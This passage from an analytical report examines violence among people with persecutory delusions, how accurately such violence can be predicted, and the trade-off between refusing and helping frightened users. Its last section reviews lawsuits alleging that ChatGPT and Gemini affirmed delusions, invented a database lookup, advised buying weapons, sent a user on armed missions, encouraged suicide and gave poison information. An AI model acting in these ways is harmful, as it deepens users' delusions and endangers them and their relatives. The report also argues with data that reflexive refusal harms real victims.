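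O'Reilly's Irish forensic sample had a higher share of mainly planned acts (31%), perhaps because about half of those patients had killed someone. Both samples came from the courts, which tend to see the most serious cases. The Canadian courts had already decided that mental disorder explained the offences, so it is less surprising that everyone in the planned group was deluded.

An attacker with psychosis may or may not plan the attack. In the European study, two of the five attackers who showed no sign of planning were psychotic. One of the two killed a government minister minutes after coming across her by chance.

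Several studies have counted how often delusions motivate violence, with very different results:

- *Neuroimaging and Neurocognitive Correlates of Aggression and Violence in Schizophrenia* describes interviews with 121 psychotic offenders, in which the researcher attributed 82% of offences to the illness. In another study it cites, 40% of violent patients had committed at least one serious act that was definitely motivated by a delusion.
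- *The specificity of the Threat/Control-Override concept in schizophrenia* cites a study in which 80% of patients who had committed serious violent crimes had a delusional motive.
- Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals*, describe a Finnish study in which 66% of homicides by people with schizophrenia had a psychotic motive. In an Australian study of 88 psychotic people who had killed, 57% said that they had felt threatened beforehand.

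None of these figures counts persecutory motives. The Australian figure comes closest, but some of the people it includes may have faced a real threat. Offenders also explain their motives after the event, when a delusional motive could affect their sentence.

In O'Reilly and colleagues' sample, patients with persecutory delusions had committed less serious violence overall, but persecutory delusions involving a sense of betrayal were linked to more serious violence, including homicide. People can feel betrayed only by someone they trusted, so this finding suggests that relatives and friends are at greater risk than strangers.

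Räsänen and colleagues also found that strangers were the victims in only about 13% of homicides by psychotic people, based on 13 studies of 1,438 offenders. Cases involving politicians are therefore a poor guide to the usual victim. A man who believes that his mother is poisoning him already knows where she sleeps and when she is alone. He doesn't need to research her movements, so he might not ask an assistant for planning help before attacking her.

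### Which signs could appear in requests

None of these studies examined requests to an assistant. The matches below are inferences from the definitions, and each request has common explanations unrelated to violence.

| What the user might ask or write | Closest warning behaviour | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Returns again and again to one named person | Fixation | A lasting dispute, or a real stalker |
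| Asks about that person's routine or whereabouts | Research | Wanting to avoid them, or to deliver legal papers |
| Asks how to get a weapon | Preparation | Self-protection or sport |
| Fixes a date or asks for a schedule | Planning | A court hearing, or a plan to move out safely |
| Asks for help with a will or farewell letters | Last resort | Suicidal thoughts, fear of being killed, or ordinary foresight |
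| Writes that nothing else has worked | Last resort | Suicidal thoughts, or police who ignored a real threat |

Questions about someone's whereabouts and about weapons are the closest to pathway behaviour, but a frightened person might also ask them purely for protection. The request alone often doesn't reveal the motive, but how the person wants to use the answer might. Someone who wants to avoid a neighbour could manage with advice about safer routes, while someone planning a confrontation would need to know where the neighbour will be.

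A person with persecutory delusions who is putting their affairs in order may be suicidal, so this deserves attention even when there is no sign of a threat to anyone else. Three of the 24 European attackers had intended to die in the attack, but suicidal thoughts are far more common among people with persecutory delusions than plans to kill others.

Combinations of warning behaviours may be more informative than single ones. In the survey of people who had made threats, violent participants reported an average of 5.3 warning behaviours, compared with 2.1 for the others. An assistant could notice a combination only if it kept track of earlier messages, and it might still miss one if the person split the requests between several assistants or did the research with a search engine.

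However, an assistant might see research and preparation that nobody saw before. The politicians' attackers left letters and lawsuits because those were meant for other people. People usually do research and preparation in private, but a user who asks a chatbot for help with them leaves a dated record.

### People who prepare and then stop

Studying only attackers cannot show how reliable a warning sign is, because it leaves out people who did the same thing but did not attack. Suppose all 24 attackers in a study had looked up where their victim would be. If 24,000 other people had made the same search and harmed nobody, only about one searcher in a thousand would have gone on to attack.

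*Beyond binary*, a study of people referred to counter-terrorism services, found a relevant mental health diagnosis in about 70% of those involved in violence and about 70% of those who were not violent. Without the nonviolent comparison group, the first figure could have suggested a link between diagnosis and violence.

Hindsight can also bias these studies. Once researchers know that a man stabbed someone, they are likely to treat a knife he bought a month earlier as preparation, though they would have ignored the purchase if he had only cooked with it. Researchers can miss real warnings too, because friends may not have noticed them or may prefer not to mention them. James and colleagues suspected that some attackers who seemed to have given no warning had given one.

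People who prepare an attack but don't carry it out leave few records, because there is no attack to investigate. Someone might find out a neighbour's working hours, wait by the stairs and then go home. Nobody knows how many people do this, or whether they stop because the fear passes, a relative steps in or the plan proves too difficult. Planning help could be dangerous if difficulty is often the reason, but delay might be enough to prevent an attack if the fear usually passes by itself.

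In the royal family study, James and colleagues recommended getting treatment for those who were mentally ill rather than trying to pick out the tiny minority who would become dangerous, which they considered virtually impossible. They compared this approach to reducing diabetes by encouraging a whole population to exercise. Since no team could deal with everyone, they thought a team would have to concentrate on the groups most likely to cause problems. Most of the people treated would never have attacked anyone, but treatment could still improve their lives.

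## How well harm can be predicted, and what each kind of error costs

The few people who will become dangerous are hard to pick out, but psychiatrists have to try because the mental health laws of most rich countries require them to judge whether a patient is likely to hurt someone. The accuracy of their predictions is the best available guide to how often an AI assistant would be wrong if it tried to judge which frightened users were about to do harm.

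Four figures describe how well a test predicts violence:

- Sensitivity is the share of people who go on to be violent whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people who do not go on to be violent whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to be violent.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not.

Positive and negative predictive values depend heavily on the base rate, so the same test can be right about most of the people it flags in one group and wrong about nearly everyone it flags in another.

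### Clinicians and a 16-item calculator

*Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' judgement with the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV). This free online calculator uses 16 facts about a patient, such as age, sex, past violent crime and drug misuse, to estimate the probability of violence over the next year. The researchers used the records of 1,145 people whom two English services had assessed for early psychosis. They noted whether the clinician had recorded a risk of violence, calculated the OxMIV score from the same notes, and searched police and health records for the following 12 months. In that time, 131 people (11%) were violent, meaning that police recorded a violent offence or the notes described an incident with a weapon or an injury.

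Clinicians had recorded a risk in 167 patients, of whom 52 were later violent. They had missed 79 of the 131 who became violent. OxMIV, set to flag anyone with at least a 10% risk, would have flagged about 93 of those 131, but also roughly 345 patients who were not violent, compared with 115 for the clinicians. It would have produced five or six extra false alarms for each extra violent patient it found.

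The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, because nobody asked them for a prediction and the researchers had to infer one from routine notes. Some apparent false alarms may also have been successes, if a clinician saw a risk and arranged help that prevented the violence.

Of the 103 patients who had disclosed a past violent offence, 36 (35%) were violent in the following year, a higher share than among patients the clinicians or OxMIV flagged. But nearly three quarters of the violent patients had disclosed no such offence. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, argues that statistical tools will miss most first acts of violence because the tools' strongest predictor is past behaviour.

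OxMIV's accuracy has varied a lot between countries. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues built it from Swedish national registers and tested how well it predicted a violent crime conviction within a year among 16,387 patients from other parts of Sweden (*Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, 2017). Lamsma, Yu and colleagues tested how well it predicted any physical assault over three years among 637 Dutch patients with schizophrenia and related disorders (*Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour*, 2022).

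| Who or what made the prediction | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, England | 11% | 40% | 89% | 31% | 92% |
| OxMIV, England (10% cut-off) | 11% | 71% | 66% | 22% | 95% |
| OxMIV, Sweden (5% cut-off) | about 1% | 62% | 94% | 11% | over 99% |
| OxMIV, Netherlands (5% cut-off) | 9% | 25% | 90% | 21% | 92% |

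The negative predictive values are less impressive than they look because few patients were violent. Only about 1% of the Swedish patients were convicted of a violent crime, so declaring every patient safe would also have been right about 99% of the time. In England, it would have been right 89% of the time. OxMIV improved this to 95%, but about 38 of the 131 violent patients would still have been in the group it classed as safe.

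Longer assessments do no better. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023, with Fazel as senior author) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Most of the studies reported only the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who becomes violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For the four tools with enough good data on violent reoffending, the pooled figures ran from 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.75 for OxMIV in England and 0.67 in the Netherlands. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, partly because almost none had checked whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened.

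Better tools may not make predictions much more accurate. Buchanan points out that violence may be partly random even for one individual, so if the same year ran again, different patients would be violent. Whether a patient gets into a fight may depend on who happens to be at the bus stop. If Buchanan is right, more information about the person can improve accuracy only up to a limit.

An assistant would also have different information from OxMIV, which uses facts from a medical record and doesn't include what the person believes, feels or is asking for. The assistant has the request, which may show anger, but usually has no information about past convictions. None of the figures in the table can be applied to an assistant.

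### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Large and Nielssen (2011), in *Probability and loss*, imagined a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which they considered improbably good. If one patient in ten commits an assault each year, about 30% of the patients the tool flags will do so. If one patient in 10,000 with schizophrenia commits a homicide each year, one in 2,500 of those flagged will do so.

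Killings of strangers are rarer still. Large and Nielssen put them at about one per 15 million people in the general population per year, and cite an estimate that services would have to detain 35,000 people with schizophrenia for a year to prevent one. Such killings attract a great deal of publicity and have changed mental health law in several places. Risk assessment also spread in response to them, which Large and Nielssen find ironic because it cannot predict them.

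Buchanan made a similar calculation for less extreme violence, using the published accuracy of an established tool (73% sensitivity, 63% specificity). At a base rate of 10%, a hospital would have to detain five flagged patients to prevent one from being violent. At the rate found in an American study, where 3.6% of patients committed serious violence in six months, it would have to detain 15. When violence is this rare, the base rate affects that number more than the quality of the test does, and raising the tool's sensitivity by a fifth would only reduce it to 13.

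The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 users with persecutory delusions ask an AI assistant for help, and 50 of them would go on to do serious harm. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 40 of the 50. With 90% specificity, it also flags 995 of the other 9,950. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a group in which 1,200 would do serious harm.

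| Illustration: 10,000 deluded users | 50 would do serious harm | 1,200 would do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 960 |
| Wrongly flagged | 995 | 880 |
| Missed | 10 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 4% | about 52% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, and its combination of sensitivity and specificity is better than any in the table of real results. Yet in the first group it is wrong about 24 of every 25 people it flags. A flag is still informative there, because about 4% of flagged users do serious harm, compared with 0.5% of the whole group.

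Predicting suicide poses the same problem. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) describe a 1983 study by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the patients rated as high risk did not kill themselves, and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They report that later prospective studies had similar results.

About three quarters of the patients with persecutory delusions in Freeman's study had recently had suicidal thoughts. If a detector of suicidal thoughts with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity were used in a group like that, about 96% of the people it flagged would have had them. An assistant is therefore much more likely to be right if it guesses that such a person has been thinking about suicide than if it guesses that they will attack someone.

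### A year is not a request

Among the East London patients, 11.8% had been seriously violent in the year before they first reached services, and 11% of the patients in Whiting's study were violent in the year after assessment. These figures are shares of people over a whole year, but an assistant has to decide about one request at a time, so they don't show that the right-hand column of the illustration is the realistic one.

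Suppose that 100 such patients each ask an assistant for help with their persecutors 100 times a year, and that 11 of them commit one violent act each. If one request comes shortly before each act, then 11 of the 10,000 requests, or about 0.1%, are soon followed by violence. Even this figure is probably too high, since some of the violence will have nothing to do with the persecutors or with anything the assistant wrote.

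An average risk across all requests will be too low for some and too high for others. A question about a neighbour's working hours from someone who has just described wanting to hurt him is far more worrying than a question about door chains. Patients who reach a psychosis service are also not typical of people who confide a suspicion to a chatbot, because somebody has usually been concerned enough to refer them.

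A detector that checks every request can also wrongly flag the same person many times. With 90% specificity, it would flag a harmless user about ten times in 100 requests. It could therefore interrupt nearly everyone who uses the assistant often, even though a 10% false positive rate seems to affect only one user in ten.

Reviews disagree on whether short-term predictions are easier. *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital* cites a review in which ward checklists for predicting violence over the next 24 hours did better than more general tools. Buchanan cites reviews that allowed for differences in base rates and found no advantage in predicting over shorter periods. Ward staff can also watch a patient's behavior throughout the day, which an AI assistant can't do.

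### The cost of refusing harmless people

The first illustration assumed that every user was deluded. In practice, some users would actually be persecuted, and stalking victims in particular might sound much like people with delusions.

Sheridan and James (2015), in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*, tried to find out how often such complaints are delusional. They used an anonymous online questionnaire, and 1,040 people who considered themselves victims met the research definition of stalking. Of these, 128 (12.3%) said an organised group was responsible. The researchers compared them with 128 people chosen at random from those who reported an individual stalker. They judged all 128 group-stalking complaints likely to be delusional, compared with five (3.9%) of the individual-stalking complaints.

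If the 3.9% holds for everyone who reported an individual stalker, about 164 of the 1,040 complaints were delusional and the other 84% were presumably real. An assistant that refused to help anyone who reported being stalked would refuse about five real victims for every deluded person. A rule that treated only complaints about organised groups as doubtful would do much better. It could still go wrong, because the researchers had only written answers and could not investigate the complaints. A woman whose former partner has persuaded his friends and relatives to watch her might describe something that sounds like a delusion.

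Refusing to help a real victim can do as much harm as helping someone act on a delusion. Someone who can't get advice on finding a tracking device or leaving home safely may be injured or killed, so refusing may not always be the cautious choice.

Being disbelieved can also do harm, as it did to the woman whose psychiatrists treated her true belief about her husband as a delusion. People with delusions may react badly to disbelief too. Large and Nielssen note the criticism that risk assessment alienates patients from decisions about their care and leads to discrimination against those labelled dangerous who harm nobody. It is much less certain how often such experiences drive people away from treatment, and the idea that a chatbot's refusal could do so is a further guess.

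The study of released prisoners suggests that losing contact with treatment could raise the risk of violence, but it included very few untreated people with schizophrenia. The National Elf Service, a website that appraises mental health research, found many arithmetic errors in the study's tables. It also noted that prisoners whose treatment had stopped on release were no more violent than those without psychosis, which weakens the case that stopping treatment is dangerous.

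Fazel and colleagues warn that tools which overestimate the risk of violence may add to stigma, but this harm is not clear-cut. In *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 clinicians and 12 patients and carers about OxMIV and did not find stigma to be a major worry. Patients and carers thought that a structured set of questions could make conversations about violence more open, and one carer valued the chance to hear that the risk was low. However, the researchers had trouble recruiting patients who had used the tool and patients with a serious history of violence, who would have had the most to fear from the label. The findings also may not apply to a chatbot that suddenly stops answering, which is very different from a discussion with a clinician who wants to help.

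A gate may also lead users to hide their beliefs. People already leave things out, like the young woman in the London study who did not mention assaulting her family. If an assistant becomes less helpful whenever someone mentions persecutors, users can learn to ask for the neighbour's working hours without explaining why. If 10 of the 40 dangerous users whom the detector caught in the first illustration did this, it would miss 20 people instead of 10. The assistant would also lose the chance to suggest another explanation to them, or to notice if one of them is suicidal. This is speculation, but a gate could be less accurate once people know how it works than it was in testing.

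### The cost of helping someone who does harm

The worst outcome is a death, usually of a relative or someone else the person knows. A man who kills his mother because of a delusion may recover in a secure hospital and realize that he has killed the person who looked after him.

Less extreme violence also harms the person who commits it. Whiting and colleagues note that violence in psychosis is associated with longer and more frequent hospital admissions, poorer functioning and a higher risk of becoming a victim. It can break up the family and friendships a patient depends on, and lead to prison. So an assistant that declines to help with an attack may protect its user as much as the neighbour.

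How much harm an act will do is hard to know in advance. Large and Nielssen observe that two people can take the same overdose with different results, and that an apparently minor assault can kill a frail old person. People also disagree about how bad an outcome is. Large and Nielssen suggest that observers may consider a patient's suicide a smaller loss than a homicide, and the killing of a relative a smaller loss than the killing of a stranger, though in each case one person has died. A safeguard designed around the outcomes that would look worst in the news would give too much attention to attacks on strangers and too little to suicide.

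Staff who screen patients for violence risk disagree about which error is worse. In *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, a study of two Swedish emergency psychiatric units, one staff member worried that colleagues rated unfamiliar patients as high risk just to be safe. Another thought that overrating risk mattered little, since nobody would treat the patient badly as a result, whereas underrating it could leave staff unprepared. The developers had chosen not to link the screening to any coercive measure. The second view makes sense where a high score leads only to extra care, but would make much less sense if it led to detention.

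Whiting and colleagues reason in the same way about OxMIV. Only about one in five of the people it flags will be violent, so they consider it essential that a flag lead only to harmless responses, such as help with drug misuse or housing. Large and Nielssen go further. They want clinicians to stop using high- and low-risk categories for decisions about care, and would offer treatment to anyone with a treatable problem, whatever the person's score. Both sides accept that most flags are wrong, but they disagree about whether such flags can still be useful, which depends on what the flags lead to.

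### When a restriction is worth its cost

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the user will do serious harm, C_H how bad that harm would be, and C_R how bad it would be to restrict someone who would have done no harm. Let *e* be the share of harm that restricting prevents. It will be close to zero if the user could find the same information elsewhere in a minute.

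If the assistant helps without restriction, the expected cost is

*p* × C_H

If it restricts, some of the harm happens anyway, and the harmless users pay for nothing:

*p* × (1 − *e*) × C_H + (1 − *p*) × C_R

Restricting is better when the second sum is smaller than the first. Subtracting *p* × (1 − *e*) × C_H from both sides leaves

(1 − *p*) × C_R < *p* × *e* × C_H

and solving for *p* gives the threshold: restrict when

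*p* > C_R ÷ (C_R + *e* × C_H)

Whiting and colleagues use a simpler version of this rule to explain OxMIV's cut-off. Choosing to act at a 10% risk means treating a missed act of violence as nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. With C_R = 1, C_H = 9 and an intervention that always works (*e* = 1), the formula gives 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. In both, serious harm counts as a loss of 20,000 units, and the restriction prevents a tenth of that harm.

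The first restriction has the assistant ask, before helping, whether anyone is in immediate danger. A harmless user loses a few seconds and may be slightly annoyed, which counts as 1 unit. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2,000), or about 0.05%.

In the second case, the assistant refuses all help to someone who wants to leave home tonight. Suppose one wrong refusal in twenty leads to serious harm, perhaps because the person runs out into the dark without a plan. A wrong refusal then does an average of 1,000 units of harm (a twentieth of 20,000), and the threshold is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 2,000), or about 33%.

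In the group of 10,000 users of whom 50 would do serious harm, those the detector flags have about a 4% chance of doing so, and those it clears have about a 0.1% chance. Both figures are above the 0.05% threshold for asking, so the assistant should ask everyone its question, and the detector adds nothing to that decision. Both are far below the 33% threshold for refusing, so the assistant should not refuse to help even flagged users. Refusal would be justified only for flagged users in the second group, which has 1,200 dangerous users, because 52% of those flagged there would do serious harm.

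### Why a single threshold fails

Suppose a company restricts help whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%. In the first group of 10,000, this rule applies to the 1,035 flagged users.

If the assistant refuses to help, it prevents about four cases of harm, a tenth of those from the 40 people who are dangerous. It also wrongly refuses 995 people. At the assumed rate of one in twenty, about 50 of them come to serious harm as a result, so refusing causes roughly twelve times as much harm as it prevents.

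If the restriction is to ask the question, the rule is too lenient. It saves 8,955 harmless users a few seconds each, but the assistant never asks the ten dangerous users whom the detector missed. Asking them would prevent about one case of serious harm. Raising the threshold would make the detector miss more dangerous users, and lowering it would lead to more wrongful refusals.

The value of *e* also varies between requests, and nobody has measured it for any of them. If restricting prevents only one harm in a thousand because a search engine would give the same answer, the threshold rises from 0.05% to about 5%, even for the question that does little harm to refuse. A refusal might also anger a frightened person or convince them that the assistant is part of the plot. If refusing makes harm more likely on balance, *e* is negative and refusing doesn't help at any level of risk.

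Evidence from clinics suggests that *e* depends on what comes with the restriction, because noticing a risk seems to prevent little unless somebody then does something useful about it. Whiting and colleagues found that OxMIV had only a limited effect on the support clinicians offered. Their 2026 paper cites two relevant trials. In one, risk assessment by itself did not reduce reoffending among forensic outpatients. In the other, set in an emergency department, screening for suicide risk produced clearly better results than usual care only when staff followed it with an intervention.

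One user can be at risk of several kinds of harm. Large and Nielssen define total risk as the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its loss, and point out that no existing tool calculates it. The same factor can also be associated with a lower risk of one harm and a higher risk of another. In their reviews of earlier studies, depressed mood was associated with less violence in first-episode psychosis, but it is a risk factor for suicide. A check for violence risk alone might therefore clear a despairing user who asks how to get a gun, even though that user is the person most likely to die.

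## Incidents alleged in court: chatbots, paranoid beliefs and practical help

Several lawsuits allege that a chatbot gave practical help to someone who believed that others meant them harm. Most public knowledge of these conversations comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, which give the plaintiff's version of events before any court has tested it. A complaint can quote the chatbot's exact words if the plaintiff has screenshots or recordings, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the exchanges that best support their case.

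### Soelberg: suspicions about a mother

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. He had spent months talking to the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. Cyprus Mail notes that critics have called this version sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users.

Soelberg believed that a vast conspiracy was watching him and trying to kill him. He posted several hours of videos of himself scrolling through his chats. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him, that a printer in the home was a surveillance device, and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him. TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT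 drove man to murder his mother* (2025) quotes another alleged reply, that he was "100% right to be alarmed."

The reported exchanges show fear and a belief in his own divine purpose, but little anger. The lack of anger is weak evidence about his mood, because lawyers who blame a chatbot for frightening him had no reason to pick out angry messages.

ChatGPT may not have given Soelberg any planning help. No reported exchange contains a time, place or method for an attack, and Collins and colleagues found nothing in the public chats about killing his mother or himself. He also lived with his mother, so he didn't need help finding her.

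But the mother's estate does allege that ChatGPT gave a lot of help with interpreting evidence, which is a form of planning help. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), Soelberg thought that receipts, shipping delays and phone masts contained messages for ChatGPT to decode. The chatbot allegedly listed more than ten attempts on his life and praised him for outwitting his enemies. If the estate is right, ChatGPT was crediting his precautions for his survival, and Freeman thinks this is one way such beliefs persist. A gate that checked only for questions about weapons or someone's whereabouts would have blocked nothing in the public chats.

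The estate also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional. The estate could not have known this when it sued, because OpenAI had declined to give it the full chat history.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but did not respond to the allegations. It said it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards support. The mother's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025, and Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April 2026. The ruling decided only whether the two suits could proceed at the same time.

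### Gavalas: missions near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for everyday tasks such as shopping and travel. His wife wanted a divorce, and he was facing a domestic violence charge. The family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* gives the fullest account of the case, describing the complaint his father filed against Google in March 2026.

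The father alleges that Gemini adopted a romantic persona that his son had not asked for. Gavalas came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, was his wife, and was being held captive near Miami's airport. Gemini allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

The practical help went much further than in the Soelberg case. International Business Times UK reports that Gavalas photographed the number plate of a black car and sent the picture to Gemini. The chatbot replied as if it had looked the plate up in a database, and identified the car as part of an operation against him. It also allegedly advised him to buy weapons unofficially and offered to find him a dealer.

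According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Gavalas went armed to a storage area near the airport on 29 September. His instructions were to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to become the chatbot's body, and to leave no witnesses. No truck came, and a second mission on 1 October also failed. The chatbot then allegedly encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together, and he died on 2 October.

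These missions gave him a date, a place and something to do there, much like the if-then plans in the planning experiments. The alleged instructions also named real companies and locations, so he could follow them. It is unclear what he would have done if a truck had arrived. His father's lawyers credit luck, while the headline of *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes him as resisting the chatbot's call for mass violence.

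The quoted messages express love and fear. Near the end he wrote that he was terrified of dying, and the father alleges that Gemini kept encouraging him.

Google replied that the conversation was fantasy role-play, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The father alleges that when his son asked whether this was role-play, the chatbot answered no. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and return to the story in the next. If so, a test that checks only for hotline referrals would miss the problem with this conversation.

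Google's systems had allegedly flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. O'Brien notes that it is unclear whether any human reviewer saw the most alarming chats. The suit is in federal court in San Jose. The first case conference was due in June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

Unlike most planning help, the invented number-plate search gave Gavalas something he could not have found elsewhere, a false report that his pursuers had followed him home. A rule against pretending to search a database also would not make the assistant less useful to honest users. A woman with a real stalker needs to know that the assistant can't trace a plate, because a false answer might lead her to fear the wrong car or trust the wrong one.

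### Gates: questions about self-protection

James Gates, a North Carolina man, sued OpenAI on 5 November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him as their marriage broke down. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* reports that prosecutors charged her in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, then dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. Almost everything about her beliefs and actions is an allegation, and no court has found that she was deluded, that she planned to kill him or that she gave him anything harmful.

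According to Gates, his wife first used ChatGPT for work and household questions, then began asking about her marriage. He alleges that it fed her "mistrust and delusions" that he was spying on her and meant to leave her and her children with nothing. He attributes suspicion and fear to her, and the reported extracts do not describe anger.

She then allegedly asked about a poison, saying her husband might use it on her. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT giving information about the poison's effects and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, the chatbot reportedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason." Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a further allegation that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" for killing her husband and escaping punishment.

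In September 2025, Gates found a handwritten note that allegedly listed poisons and included reminders to delete conversations and log out of ChatGPT. He had fallen violently ill some months earlier, from an unknown cause. The note might be evidence of a plan, but it does not show that anyone carried the plan out or that it caused his illness.

OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police. The ban suggests that the company objected to something in the account, but does not confirm Gates's interpretation of the chats. The suit is new, and his wife's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

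The claim that her suspicions were delusions also comes from the man she suspected. He may be right, but his word alone can't settle it. The same is true of the unfaithful husband whose wife was treated by psychiatrists for a delusion.

### The California stalking suit

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April for a woman using the name Jane Doe, concerns her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody in medicine took him seriously, GPT-4o allegedly told him that powerful forces were watching him and treated helicopters near his home as evidence.

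Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT had scored him as "level 10 in sanity." After she ended the relationship, he allegedly used it to produce dozens of reports about her, styled as psychological assessments. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. Another described her efforts to get him help as manipulation. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

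Anger is much clearer in this case than in the other three. He insulted Doe, accused her of abusing him and left voicemails threatening to injure her. He also allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead, then sent it to her and her family. Doe twice considered suicide, thinking that her death might protect her relatives from him.

Police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and the court found him unfit to stand trial. A separate warrant covered misdemeanour harassment and stalking. In April the criminal court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

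Doe alleges that OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 28 August 2025 an automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and OpenAI closed it. The company rejected his appeal that day, then restored the account the next day and apologised.
- Over the following days he sent OpenAI urgent, confused emails, one with a link to a report that named Doe.
- On 13 November Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her and asked for a permanent ban. A support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling," but she heard nothing more.

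OpenAI, however, says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If Doe's quotations from the November emails are accurate, at least one part of OpenAI had by then known for almost five months. A spokesperson also said that the company had continued to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

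Doe's evidence has gaps too. She had no direct access to his chats when she sued, so her lawyers worked from the reports he sent her, his descriptions of the conversations, and emails he had copied her on. They rely heavily on a screenshot showing two chat titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation." They write that both chats were in the account when an OpenAI employee reviewed it in August. But he sent the screenshot in late September, and elsewhere they cite the same titles as evidence that he got worse after the review, so the employee may never have seen those chats.

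The second title may also be much less sinister than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The complaint supports this guess, because it lists a document of his on that subject. An automated system might have misread the same material as a plan for mass killing. In that case, the August flag was a false positive about weapons, even though the man was dangerous. This is speculation, because the complaint doesn't show what triggered the flag.

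On 13 April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chats. OpenAI objected that cutting off all access could violate the man's right to free speech. Volokh shares this concern, partly because the man was not a party to the case and so could not argue against the order. Volokh notes that OpenAI could close the account voluntarily without raising the same constitutional problem.

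### Anger, targets and missed chances

| | Soelberg | Gavalas | Gates | California stalking suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the reported exchanges | Little; mainly fear | Little; mainly love and fear | Not described | Insults, accusations and threats |
| Person at risk | His mother, then himself | Strangers, then himself | Her husband | His former girlfriend |
| Help allegedly given | Interpreting ordinary objects as evidence | Invented search, weapons advice, missions, encouragement of suicide | Information about poison and a plan | Reports about her and a coded message |
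| Known chances to interrupt | His public videos | 38 account flags | None reported before the husband found the note | Account closure, his emails, her report |
| Latest reported stage | Federal suit allowed to proceed | Early stages | Newly filed | Account suspended pending a hearing |

The cohort studies suggest that these cases would involve anger, but only the stalking suit clearly shows it. This is weak evidence against those studies, because four cases are very few and the anger may be in unpublished messages. Soelberg's and Gavalas's deaths do fit the clinical evidence on suicide.

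Most of the people at risk were relatives or partners, as in the research on homicide by people with psychosis. But relatives and partners are also the most likely to discover the chats and sue. Someone who attacked a stranger after similar conversations might never appear in this kind of record.

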